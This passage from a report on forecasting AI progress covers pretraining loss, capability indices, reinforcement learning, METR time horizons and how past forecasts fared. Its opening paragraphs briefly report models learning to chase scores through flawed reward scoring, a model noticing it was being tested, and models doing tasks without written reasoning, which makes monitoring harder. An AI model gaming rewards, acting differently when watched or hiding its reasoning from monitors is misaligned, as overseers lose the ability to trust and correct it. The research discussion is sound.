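Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the scoring of even one can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody intended. The evidence for larger base models being safer comes from automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four recent Claude models, where lower scores are better:

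| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan thinks better pretraining would also improve the models that do the monitoring.

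Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these would be more useful to a forecaster than loss alone.

### Trends in the capability indices

The ECI began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared, well before the trend in OpenAI's loss changed. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

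Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully. It covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems. To build the mathematics index, Epoch assumed that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

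$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. With $a_j = 1$, a model 2 units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

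Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that rise faster and faster. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then added one more observation and repeated this. This is a better test than checking which curve fits the full data best, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

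Three of the four measures had accelerated. Fitting separate lines gave the best predictions overall, with a one-time jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The exception was WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fit best. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that has not been a focus of reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The same speed-up may not apply to legal advice or management.

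In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If the whole industry had sped up twice, progress should now be four times as fast as before, but each company's pace doubled only once, at different times. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic sped up because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived there later.

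This is plausible, and it weakens the argument that Anthropic's recent speed-up must come from AI doing research, but it doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 AECI points over its predecessor by February 2025 with no change in loss, so Anthropic was benefiting from later training well before late 2025. Anthropic's loss also fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between then and April 2026, so better pretraining probably contributed to the speed-up.

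If reinforcement learning caused a speed-up, it may be temporary. A comment from around the release of Grok 4 and GPT-5, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that companies were rapidly raising their reinforcement learning compute towards the level used for pretraining. A company that starts at 1% of its pretraining compute can increase its reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold before the two are equal. After that, both can grow only as fast as the total budget. The comment estimates that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would have brought the long-term trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. The ECI trend had not slowed by mid-2026. The top score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June, a rate of about 15 points a year.

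### Why the indices have no matching break in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but METR found no matching break in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI, which accompanies *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's index gives a similar result for OpenAI's models, whose progress was slower in the period that includes the large fall in loss. They gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 a year, and 27 points in the next 19 months, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 17 a year.

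Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think a model's score depends on both its base loss and how well it uses many output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed in their balance of the two. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress.

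Suppose better use of tokens added 12 points to the index in 2025 and better pretraining added 2. If pretraining then added 9 points in 2026 and token use added 5, the index would rise by 14 points in both years, despite a sharp break in loss. This requires progress in token use to slow at about the time pretraining improved. That may be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved staff and compute from token use to pretraining.

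The scales could also hide a break. The size of a gap on the ECI depends on the statistical model behind the index, as with IQ, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not represent the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. The public ECI and Anthropic's version, the AECI, also differ more at the top. Their scores for o1 are 0.2 points apart, but Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI and 169.9 on the AECI, a gap equal to about six months of progress at 14 points a year.

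A forecaster who had extrapolated the ECI through 2026 would have done reasonably well without knowing anything about OpenAI's loss. But an index measures only the abilities its benchmarks test. If lower loss mainly helped with research mathematics, and few of the benchmarks tested that, the index would not capture the most important change.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using abilities the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The versions trained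 by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A test has equal numbers of easier and harder problems, and the models have these chances of success on each attempt:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, per attempt | 20% | 90% |
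| Harder problem, per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with 1 attempt | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the base model solves a given harder problem at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. Reinforcement learning has made the usual approach much more reliable but eliminated a rare approach that the harder problems needed. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly made the model sample good reasoning more often, and that the base model could already produce that reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, could enable the model to solve new problems.

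One reply is that a base model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, particularly when it has hundreds of attempts at a problem whose answer is a short number. Also in 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if an AI judge found both the reasoning and the answer correct. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on competition mathematics even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judge recognises bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found valid reasoning from the base models.

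Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts the researchers gave it. But the starting model had already trained on solutions from a stronger reasoning model, so this was not a direct test of a base model. Microsoft avoided that problem with MAI-Thinking-1, which was meant to learn its abilities itself rather than from another model. Its scores kept rising over long training, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because the scores measure success on a single attempt, where both sides agree that reinforcement learning helps.

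In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue offered a way to reconcile the results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve when the problems were slightly beyond their ability, but added little when pretraining had already covered the problems well or when the problems were far out of reach. The last result fits how the algorithm works, since a model that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from.

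The distinction is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task 67% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for a user who can't check 1,250 attempts, the trained model can do something new.

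Forecasters can test a base model by giving it many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, reinforcement learning might make it reliable within months, especially when a program can check the answer. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's programming scores from the rare successes of smaller models. If the base model never succeeds, the forecast is much less certain, because the model may first need better pretraining or training on easier versions of the problem.

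## How published forecasts of AI capability have fared

Many published forecasts of AI progress can now be checked because their target dates have passed. Before 2023, forecasters mostly underestimated progress in language and mathematics, but in 2025 several overestimated progress in software.

### The 2016 expert survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. Between 24 and 52 of them answered questions about each of 32 milestones. The table gives the median answers for five milestones as calendar years. Nobody has run exactly the tests the survey described, so the dates in the last column are approximate.

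| Milestone | Median forecast | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not yet |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

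In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on computer code, could write short Python functions from a description. In March 2023, GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. But in November 2026, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expected robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

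The language forecasts were only about one to four years too slow. The respondents did much worse on the spacing between tasks. They put the history essay and the Putnam contest 24 years apart, but models reached the two within about three years of each other. We would expect this kind of error if respondents treated each task as a separate problem that needed its own breakthrough. That isn't the whole explanation, because the Putnam result also depended on a reinforcement learning stage that nobody was using for language models in 2016.

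A forecaster who had made the opposite assumption, that every task on the list was part of one general trend, would also have been wrong about laundry. The respondents expected it before translation, and it will come at least three years after. Pretraining on text helped with essays, code and translation together because they all use text, but it did little to improve how robots handle objects.

The answers also depended on the wording. The respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, a logically similar question, they gave 122 years. For the job of AI researcher, the median ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where respondents had studied. A reader could therefore have cited the same survey for either 2061 or 2138 as the experts' estimate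 of when machines would overtake people.

For several years, the forecast for when machines would outperform people at everything hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports that the 2019 round put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2060, although forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. The date was again about 2060 in a 2022 round, but 2047 in the next round, in late 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds, and the forecast moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Researchers seem to have adjusted after seeing pretraining's results in a product, even though the scaling laws and GPT-3 had been public since 2020.

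### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. These are the medians for the best score by the end of June 2022, and what happened:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
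| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.1% |

Both text results were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, and the MATH score was higher than almost anything they had considered plausible. Their median forecast for MATH in mid-2025 was 52%, so models made nearly four years of expected progress in one year. The forecasters were too optimistic about the image test.

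The forecasters had good reason to expect slow progress on MATH. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Dan Hendrycks and the benchmark's other creators had extrapolated that trend and estimated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, almost $2 \times 10^{23}$ times fewer than that estimate.

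Minerva beat the median forecast on MATH because of how Google trained and used it, not because of its size. It started as PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored only 8.8%, below the median forecast. Google then trained it further on mathematical web pages and papers, which raised the score by about 25 points to 33.6%. Having the model write many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer added about 17 more points.

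The results on MMLU were similar. Gopher came close to the forecast in December 2021, and the rest of the gain came from Chinchilla, which divided about the same compute better between model size and training data. On both benchmarks, the forecasters would have been roughly right if companies had kept scaling up the methods of 2020. Their error came much more from underestimating efficiency and adaptation than from misjudging spending.

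### Forecasts that misjudged reinforcement learning

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts, who made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. Some of the questions concerned AI benchmarks in 2025. The institute later reported how likely each group had thought the outcomes that actually occurred:

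| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025, with reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Google published Minerva's result early in the tournament, so participants had time to account for how quickly models could improve at mathematics, but they couldn't foresee how well reinforcement learning would work on problems with checkable answers. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions, perhaps because they gave more weight to how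 slowly things usually change.

By early 2025, after o1 and o3, some forecasters made the opposite mistake. In April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They called 2027 their most likely year, with medians somewhat later. Kokotajlo already had a good record. In 2021 he had written a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. (The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, is one of the scenario's authors.)

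Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for its first year with what happened. They estimated that the measures they could put numbers on had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Forecasters surveyed by AI Digest were also too optimistic about this test, predicting a best score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual best was 81%.

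Spending doesn't explain these misses. Compute grew roughly as fast as the scenario assumed, except possibly for the largest single training run, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. AI Digest's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters therefore underestimated revenue in the same year that they overestimated scores on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. Part of the reason may be that SWE-bench scores were already high and the remaining problems were harder or badly specified, but the forecasters had also expected more from reinforcement learning than it delivered in those months.

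### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks with a maximum score are awkward for long-range forecasts, because nobody can extend a trend past 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this by using the length of tasks. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from seconds to hours, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

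$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and $\beta = 0.6$. It succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people. The model itself may take much less time, and it may still fail at some tasks that take a person two minutes.

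The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. The two middle rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal (2026) describes it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
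|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates for single years are rough because they rest on only a few record-setting models, but the difference between doubling times compounds quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A seven-month doubling time would have brought the best model to about 16 hours a year later, and a 3.6-month doubling time to about 50. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

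People who followed the measure closely still both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that scaled-up reinforcement learning might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and raised the guess to more than 100 hours. A working week is about the top of Cotra's original range and well short of the new guess. This result is provisional because the year isn't over and METR has changed the mix of tasks.

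### Why the measure is strained

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Only 19 software tasks were longer than that, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. A test gives little information about a model's limit when the model can do nearly everything in it.

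ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might be 17 hours or 92. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts a forecast date by only about four months. The trend could still be biased if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

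The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models, and let the relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI follow any smooth curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress then look faster than it was. This effect can't explain the short doubling times of 2025 and 2026, because the best models were already beyond 30 minutes.

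The horizon's meaning is less clear for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long project can usually be split into smaller pieces, while an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among colleagues. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces and keep good records, they might handle projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

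Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

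*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If real work only lagged behind the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of about 18 months at the current doubling time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the gap is widening. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies chose different tasks and the longer horizons were reconstructed from capability index scores. It is still a good reason not to read a horizon of "a working week" as a week of any employee's work.

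### How quickly models use up new tests

| Test | Early best score | Score in November 2026 | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions | 8% | 74.2%, with tools | 22 |
| ARC-AGI-2: visual puzzles | 3% | 95.8% | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions | Under 1% | 100% on an adapted setup | 8 |

People could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra later got a perfect score on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A forecaster who saw the March scores and expected the test to stay difficult for AI models for years would have been badly wrong on either setup.

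Earlier benchmarks also had short lifetimes. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE 15 months after its launch. The low starting scores are also partly a result of how people build these tests. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, so the first scores understated what models could do on questions of similar difficulty. A forecaster can infer very little from such a test about how long models will keep failing its questions.

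"Humanity's Last Exam", by Long Phan and colleagues, forecast progress on its own benchmark more accurately than most. In January 2025, when the best models were scoring below 10%, the paper said that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. By then, the best scores were around 40% without tools and around 50% when models could search the web and run code. The forecast was slightly too fast by the first measure and about right by the second.

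### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead relied less on METR's time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

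Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

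Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

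| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's speed-up of research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

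The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods extend recent trends and much of the data comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent pace was a one-off, that alone would make several of the dates too early. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If it were 1.3 times and AI's share were still 80%, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The February date deserves the most caution, because it comes from fewer than 4% of the simulated futures in a model that had just failed, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it failed.

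Other people moved in the same direction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). These forecasts are not independent confirmations, since Patel also cites METR's report on Anthropic.

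Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI is improving fast, but doubts that it can keep speeding up its own development without much more hardware. That would require AI systems to find ways to use a roughly fixed amount of compute and data many orders of magnitude more efficiently. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks companies will probably automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

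Past efficiency gains give Erdil some support. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they could identify depended on growth in compute, so a fixed supply might slow further gains. But Anthropic has recently improved its models a great deal without enormous training runs, although its experiments still take a lot of compute. Neither fact settles what happens when AI does nearly all the research, because no company has reached that point.

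Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects laundry-folding robots and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam.
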